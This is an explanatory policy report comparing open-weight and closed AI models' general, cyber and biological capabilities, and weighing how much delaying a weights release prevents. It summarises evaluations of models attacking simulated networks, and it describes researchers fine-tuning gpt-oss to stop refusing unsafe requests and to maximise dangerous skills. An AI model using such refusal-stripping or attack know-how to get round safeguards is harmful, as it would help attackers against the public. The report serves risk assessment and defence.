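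Scores rise in jumps. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the gap in points widened immediately. The gap in months did not, because it is counted from the date closed models passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, and that date stayed the same. The gap in months then grew by one day per day, as it does whenever open developers release nothing better. A new open model can shorten the gap in months substantially while barely changing the gap in points. On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 raised the best open ECI score by less than two points, but under the strict rule it cut the gap from more than eight months to five.

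When closed models improve slowly, a model can trail them by only a few rating points and still be many months behind. The website Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In the last week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and Kimi K3, the highest-rated Chinese model, had 1488. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that users would choose the Google model about 56 times out of 100. Most people would barely notice that difference in a general conversation. But no Chinese model had matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, which had 1503 and which Anthropic had released in February, almost ten months earlier.

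A developer deciding how long to hold back its weights needs to know how soon others will match its newest model. All the figures in months describe earlier models that open models have already matched. They can't include Claude Fable 5.2 until an open model reaches its level, so if the gap has started to grow, its full length won't be known until then.

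## How large is the gap in cyber and biological capabilities?

A developer that delays releasing its weights for safety wants to hold back a few dangerous abilities, which may spread faster or slower than general ability. In most 2026 tests of cyberattack skills, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. They were further behind on long, multi-step attacks than on short exercises. The government testers who produced these figures did not publish an equivalent one for biology.

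### Short exercises and a long simulated attack

The July 2026 study by AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each on a specific skill such as finding a software flaw or solving a cryptography problem. AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person with little cyber knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, which capped how long the model could work.

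The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | On narrow tasks | On the simulated network | Cost per task, open and closed |
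|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On the network, it kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month gap fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on the network. Sonnet 4.5 beat DeepSeek V4-Pro there, even though it had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks.

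Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the wider gap on the simulated network as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious and treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

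In 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, using open models released between January and September of that year. The gap had narrowed by mid-2026, but that comparison includes only closed models released up to February. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps.

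The costs in the table cover only tasks that both models solved every time. AISI calculated them from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. Repeated attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but they are little use if it always gets stuck at the same step.

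### The American results on GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the US government, rates models in much the same way as chess players. Every model gets an ability rating A and every task a difficulty rating D, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400)).

A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI fits the ratings to results from many benchmarks, then looks for the closed American model with a similar rating.

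CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the four-month gap AISI found on narrow tasks. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in cyber than in overall ability. If that pattern is common, a general index will overstate how long open models take to acquire dangerous cyber skills. This is only one model, though, and CAISI estimated the two ratings from different sets of benchmarks.

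GLM-5.2 was a long way behind the closed models available when CAISI tested it. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's benchmarks, measures how far a model gets towards an exploit, or working attack, for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. On a set of hacking-contest puzzles, it scored 39.3, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.5 and 65.6 for Mythos Preview.

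CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters to measure their full ability. The public can't use GPT-5.5 without them, so for someone without special access, the gap between the best open model and the best usable closed one may be smaller than in these scores.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were released, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They found its cyber capabilities ahead of GLM-5.2's and well behind those of the strongest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

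| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the most severe level of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the American average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's result at the most severe level. The American models, which the institutes do not name, are probably newer than Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview scored only 57 two weeks earlier and GLM-5.2's score barely changed between the two reports.

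Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. According to AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April, so an open developer did the same about three months later. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and each run is independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But one success in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate well below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. The simulated network also has no defenders, so a failed attempt has no consequences there, but on a real network it could give the attacker away.

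The institutes did not convert Kimi K3's results into a gap in months. The model's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, so the rating has a larger margin of error than those of other models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyber than on general benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn general knowledge and programming but very little about exploits. If so, closed developers' filters slow the spread of dangerous skills even to models they don't control. However, this explanation depends on an accusation, and GLM-5.2 did better at cyber than on general benchmarks.

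### Do token limits understate open models?

AISI concedes that its setup probably understates open models' capabilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Critics think the error is larger. One commenter on Hacker News (2026), a discussion site for programmers, argues that Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens and probably reached the 100-million limit while it was still making progress. The commenter also says that GLM-5.2 gets worse as its working record grows, and that GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 at security research in a separate test.

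The complaint about the limit has some basis. A model working on a long task rereads its earlier work at every step. The commenter says AISI counts all of that repeated text, so 100 million tokens are equivalent to only about 5 million in other evaluations. In some of its own tests, CAISI counts only 2 per cent of all input tokens, plus another 23 per cent of those the model hasn't seen before. Under that rule, 95 million tokens of repeated text would use 1.9 million tokens of the budget.

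But a tight token limit also holds back closed models. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that estimated the length of cyber task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. 4o4-ai reports that ten security professionals helped the researchers calibrate the tasks' difficulty. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was 3.1 hours, but it rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the model's failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens. Giving every model a larger budget could therefore narrow or widen the gap. The study estimated that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

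When AISI reran its narrow tasks with a much larger budget of 50 million tokens per task and the full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. The network's token limit also probably doesn't explain Kimi K3's result on ExploitBench, where it never reached the most severe level on any of the 41 flaws. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI limited that test by the number of messages, 300 per task. The criticism is therefore strongest for the simulated network, where the gap was also widest.

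### Four months or six to seven?

Z.AI released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, estimated a shorter lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

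The two estimates disagree about whether an open model has caught up with the April jump. If Epoch's figure of six to seven months is right, the model launched on 18 August is at the level the frontier reached in January or February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex arrived. AISI had already found GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, level with those two models, so the open frontier would have hardly moved in two months. A gap of four months would instead put the new model at the level of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived.

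The choice of tests probably accounts for some of the disagreement, including the difference from AISI's July figure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits, the skill in which closed models improved most in the spring. A summary on jc-aiwiki (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this index, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. An index weighted so heavily toward exploits will show a wider gap than AISI's narrow tasks, which also cover other skills. The interval is too wide to read much into a difference of two or three months.

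Developers' own tests suggest that GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap considerably. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI gave it 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 that CAISI gave Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. Nobody had independently verified these results, and Z.AI and CAISI may have run ExploitBench differently. Anthropic, which has no commercial reason to overstate a rival's abilities, said in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent.

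GLM-5.3 did much worse on tasks that needed more time or more steps. In Z.AI's own timed test, it completed 105 exploit tasks after two hours and 130 after six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, although on different sets of scenarios.

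Irregular also found that, when GLM-5.3 looked for flaws in open-source code, code it recalled from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that relies on recall may do less well on private software it has never seen. Closed models may also rely on recall, so this finding casts more doubt on what such scores mean than on the size of the gap.

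### Results from late 2026

Open models came closest to closed ones in tests that gave them short, well-defined jobs. In November the Israeli company A Security ran its system of four cooperating agents with different models, giving each the same 100 leads in web applications it had built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws per run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent, ahead of the other closed models tested. Because the applications were new, the models couldn't have memorised them. But A Security did not test Anthropic's models or GPT-6 Astra, and its system had already done much of the planning that open models find hard.

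The evaluation company Vals AI tested a DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, in attacks on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a WIRED article, reports that OpenAI's model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

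Closed models have since improved further. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. There is no open-weight score to compare yet, but AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

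### Biology

For biology, there is good evidence about how capable the best models are but very little about how far open models trail them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares the best models of each period with human experts. It uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60 per cent higher than the experts.

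Laboratory work is harder than answering questions, so AISI also tested how well models help with it. In late 2024, models began to write instructions for experiments that graders judged feasible, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. People without a scientific background who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Models still struggled to complete a complicated design task from start to finish.

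AISI did not separate open from closed models in these results. It does report a gap of four to eight months, but that figure is for general ability and comes from outside data. AISI says that readers cannot draw conclusions about other capabilities from its July cyber study.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so this was a test of safeguards. CAISI's general science benchmarks cover biology, physics and chemistry. On one of them, the multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 92.9. Both scores are so close to full marks that the test is of little use for comparing the models. On FrontierScience, which uses harder olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 and Mythos Preview 83.0. Neither benchmark's results include a separate score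 for biology.

The biology gap could plausibly match the general gap of four to eight months, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that any developer can train on. If so, open models would have passed 2024 levels long ago, and a release lag could only hold back more recent advances. The biology gap could be wider if open developers leave hazardous material out of their training data, or if closed developers' filters keep such answers out of distillation. AISI could find out by running its private questions and laboratory tasks on open models.

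Meta's chemistry and biology tests of Muse Spark, the predecessor of its open model, are the closest thing to a direct measurement of the capability gap. But Meta tested the model against a risk threshold, so the results don't show how many months it trailed other developers' models.

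## What does one developer's delay prevent when rivals have already released?

Once a rival has released an equally capable model, people can download that one instead. Further delay may still prevent some harm, because models with the same overall score can differ in particular skills and in how easy they are to run. The harm that delay prevents at this point is hard to measure, and developers have mostly estimated it by comparing test scores.

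### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already pose. For example, a chatbot that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if an encyclopaedia contains the same description. The idea of marginal risk came from an earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises.

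Kapoor and colleagues propose a method for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much risk and what defences exist without open models, and then looks for evidence of what open models add. The analyst also asks how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found that six left the analysis incomplete. Those six studies don't show, on their own, that open models increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that this doesn't make them wrong.

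"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. It judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill produce them, and many of these models run on a phone. The judgement about software flaws assumes that better models won't greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and the cyber results of 2026 have made that assumption much less safe.

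The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning what the analyst compares the release with. New weights may add almost no risk compared with a rival's published weights, but quite a lot compared with the same model behind an API with good filters. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to check how well those filters work before assuming that a closed model is safe.

In June 2026, Anthropic objected to a US government order to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not practically enforce the order on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the company called the order disproportionate because the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Supporters of open weights, who are usually on the other side of this argument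 from Anthropic, made much the same case a few weeks later. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model with filters. Its availability is a good reason to let Anthropic keep selling access to a similar model, but a much weaker reason to think that publishing such a model's weights would add no risk.

### Counting the months

We assume for now that any two models with the same score are equally dangerous. As in the timeline of Developers A and B, a release lag of L months then delays open access to a model that dangerous by only min(L, g) months, where g is the number of months until a rival publishes a model with the same score.

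If g is 4 months, which is near the low end of recent estimates for cyber skills, a three-month lag postpones public access to those skills by three months. A twelve-month lag postpones it by only four, because anyone can download a rival's comparable weights for the remaining eight.

The developer doesn't know g when it sets its lag. Suppose it thinks a rival will match its model after 3, 6 or 12 months, with equal probability. The table shows how many months each lag gains.

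| Release lag | If g = 3 | If g = 6 | If g = 12 | Average months bought | Average months waited after a rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 18 months | 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 11 |

Doubling the lag from six months to twelve delays public access to comparable weights by only two more months on average. An extra month of waiting adds to that delay only if no rival has published yet. The probability of that is 1 for the first three months, two thirds for the next three, and one third from the sixth month to the twelfth.

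Much of the waste comes from fixing the date in advance. The developer could instead plan to wait up to twelve months but publish as soon as a rival releases an equal model. It would still get the average of seven months, and it would never keep waiting after a rival had released an equal model. The difficulty is deciding when a rival's model is equal.

The arithmetic counts months, which help only if defenders use them. It also ignores the benefits of publishing. Kapoor and colleagues say their own framework has the same limitation and cannot settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks.

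### The least cautious developer

With several rivals, g depends on whichever one publishes first. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 30 per cent chance of publishing an equal model in the next few months. The chance that none of them does is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent, even though each rival will probably hold back. If a developer that was certain to publish holds back instead, the chance of an open release falls from 100 to 83 per cent. If it also persuades one rival to hold back, the chance is still 76 per cent.

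Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can take a harmful step even when every member wants what is best for everyone. If each member can take the step alone and may misjudge its value, it goes ahead when even one of them thinks it should, so the group takes it more often than it ought to. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each of five developers independently has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. There is then an 83 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone on their own judgement.

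The 83 per cent figure is probably too high for real developers, because their decisions aren't independent. They see similar test results and compete for the same users, and several answer to the same government. If all five always made the same choice, the chance would be 30 per cent.

Acting alone is not always harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. When publishing a model would do more good than harm, one willing developer is enough to provide that benefit, even if the others are too cautious to publish. The principle also gives a developer little reason to keep waiting once a rival has published an equal model, since a member of the group has already taken the step.

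### Muse Spark Open on its release day

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and reported a score of 39 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In September, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had reported scores of 46 for its own open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for GLM-5.3, and 44 for Kimi K3. These scores predate a change to the index at the end of October. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He adds that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

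On this measure, Meta's delay probably prevented nothing. If Lambert is right that the open model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score by about a point, then 1.2 would have scored about 40. Kimi K3's weights were available by the end of July, and Meta first offered 1.2 on 5 August. Anyone could already download a higher-scoring model on the day the lag began, so g was zero.

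The index gives little information about dangerous skills, though. Meta could not rule out that the original Muse Spark, without its safeguards, posed a high risk in chemistry and biology. A model with a lower overall score may still be better at biology, and only running the same biology tests on the three Chinese models would show whether any of them is.

In its announcement, Meta based its safety case on the release thresholds in its own framework, not on the Chinese models. Those thresholds concern absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is regardless of what else people can download. A model can pass a test of absolute risk and still add new risk if it is the best open model at some minor but harmful skill. It can also fail that test and add no new risk if an equally dangerous model is already public.

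### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI looked at both kinds of risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually assessed open models by counting how often they refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

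The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding chosen behaviour. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and it almost entirely stopped refusing them without losing general ability. For biology, they trained it to answer questions while using a web browser. Its training material included laboratory procedures with mistakes that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking contests.

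They compared the result with the closed model o3 and three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The last row of the table covers tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against open rivals | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts seldom write down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
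| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Fixing problems in unpublished procedures | Clearly better than all of them | Worse |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser | About the same |

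Training the model on cyberattacks raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Developers have since made models much better at long tasks, so these results are weak evidence of what an open model released today could do in a cyberattack.

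OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could alter the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cyber. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a model has High capability in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability. The second question is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

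Wallace and colleagues compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of rival models, which they had not altered in the same way. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But even the ordinary gpt-oss beat the rivals on the unpublished procedures, so it seems to have brought a small real advance in one skill.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough attacker might have done better. They used small training sets and simple tools, and they did not train the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training. Even so, the study is far better evidence than a count of refusals. It is also consistent with DeepSeek and Alibaba publishing models of similar general ability within weeks. Waiting another year would probably have protected very little.

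### What equal scores can hide

The calculation with L and g treats capability as one quantity, but each skill has its own g. Suppose rivals already match a developer's model at general tasks but won't match it at designing proteins for ten months. A six-month lag then delays public access to the protein design skill by six months but doesn't delay access to the general skills. The developer should set its lag by the dangerous skill in which it has the longest lead, and a general index doesn't show which skill that is.

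Some people might also choose Muse Spark Open over a stronger Chinese model because it is cheaper or easier to run. It uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights at each step, which helps it run on two Apple desktop computers. Meta says it is the first model of its class to do so. A stronger Chinese model may need rented computers in a data centre. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies hosting a model know which model their customers are using, and could cooperate with its developer on monitoring. Nobody can monitor a model this way when it runs on someone's own computer, so a person who wants secrecy might prefer the weaker model, though people can also run smaller Chinese models at home.

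Lambert observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. Muse Spark Open arrived with support for seven popular programs for running models and for chips from four manufacturers, which would also help someone with bad intentions. The case of fake sexual images shows how much ease of use can matter, since the older tools could already produce them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only test scores, and that ease of running or retraining a model might also affect its marginal risk. It is only a guess that misuse follows ordinary popularity, however, and a skilled attacker would probably choose the strongest model.

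Safeguards that people can get around may still be worth having. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, compares them to keeping a pistol in a locked cabinet instead of on the table. The comparison is fair when the developer's model is the only one of its kind, but much weaker once a rival has published an equal model, because people who would be put off by the safeguards can use the rival's model instead.

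Other developers also learn from published weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could improve gpt-oss but couldn't have built it, and many small companies are in the same position. Strong developers use each other's work too. DeepSeek, for instance, made one of its small reasoning models by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1. Publishing early may help rivals reach the next level sooner. If it would cut their time to that level from six months to four, a delay preserves those two months, which min(L, g) for the current model doesn't count. The effect is probably small when something stronger is already available. A company looking for a starting point in October 2026 could use GLM-5.3 instead of waiting for Meta.

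### The rising baseline

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The baseline would never rise if developers published only models that were no better than the best open one, but tests aren't precise enough to enforce that rule. Some of the margins of error that Wallace and colleagues report are several percentage points wide. Suppose tests cannot detect a lead of less than 4 points, and developers publish any model that is not detectably better than the best open one. Five releases in a row, each passing the test, could then raise the level of open models by almost 20 points.

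Wallace and colleagues think developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because otherwise a series of releases could make open models dangerous even if each one adds only a little risk.

Developers can also end up using each other as an excuse. One publishes because it expects a rival to, and the rival publishes because the first one did. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would have changed little, yet the capability would have stayed closed if both had held back. This argument may therefore be sound advice for one developer but a poor defence of what they do together.

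Tse and colleagues also use the best closed models as a baseline, and their framework reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open releases that exceed them. As closed models improve, a developer can publish the same weights with less scrutiny by waiting. The reduced scrutiny makes sense to the extent that defences have improved in the meantime, but closed models can improve without defences improving.

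Tse and colleagues also think a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm a model will do. They cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still trick a model into helping, and further training by users can weaken its protections. They propose that developers decide in advance which events should lead them to repeat the comparison. A second comparison can't reverse the release, but it can change the decision about the next model.

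A developer could avoid the creeping baseline by setting a level of danger above which it won't publish, whatever its rivals have released. It would then sometimes withhold a model whose equal is already public, which prevents nothing by the min(L, g) calculation. The reason to withhold it anyway is that the limit keeps the developer from adding its own small increases in danger to the series. How much this achieves depends on how many other developers adopt a similar limit.

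### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI has written the counterfactual argument into its policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company might adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism when it appeared that April.

The full clause is narrower than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Critical is the higher level, for models that could create new kinds of threat. A forecast that some rival will soon do this is not enough. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that capability, but only on these conditions:

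- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is easy to meet when a rival has published weights. The rival's model has only trained refusals, which people can remove, so almost any working safeguard is more protective. The main restraint is then OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk, which is a test of marginal risk with the same rising baseline. The clause sets no fixed minimum. Under a separate part of the framework, OpenAI's safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so rivals' releases can influence its decisions even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

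The wording may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement by late November.

OpenAI did not need the clause to release gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High, but it has designated the newer GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model at High or above, and most of the safeguards OpenAI could offer would stop working once it published the weights. It could therefore hardly publish a model like Astra under the ordinary rules. If a rival published such a model first, OpenAI could use the clause to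 argue that it could publish its own.

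## What can defenders do with a few months?

A delay protects people only if someone uses the extra months to prepare. In July, AISI estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, so defenders who can use the strongest closed models have about that long to prepare. In 2026, defenders with early access found software flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. In biology, a few months would probably protect people even less.

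### Toner's adaptation buffers

In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this same window an "adaptation buffer". Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner argues that this cannot work for long, because any given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. A government can track the few companies training the largest models, but to keep a fixed ability out of everyone's hands, it would have to watch more people more closely every year.

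Toner prefers to use the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not an expert in the field and offers these only as examples.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can postpone the date when an ability becomes widely available, which is why she values the existing practice of keeping the newest models private. One developer can do this only until a rival publishes. The other way is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders start sooner. A rival's release can end the buffer earlier, but defenders still keep the time they gained by starting sooner.

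Toner also admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or the defences might take too long to build.

### What early access achieved

The best test so far is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, one of the partners, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts Mozilla's total for April at 423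 security fixes, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better techniques for steering models and filtering out their mistakes as much as early access.

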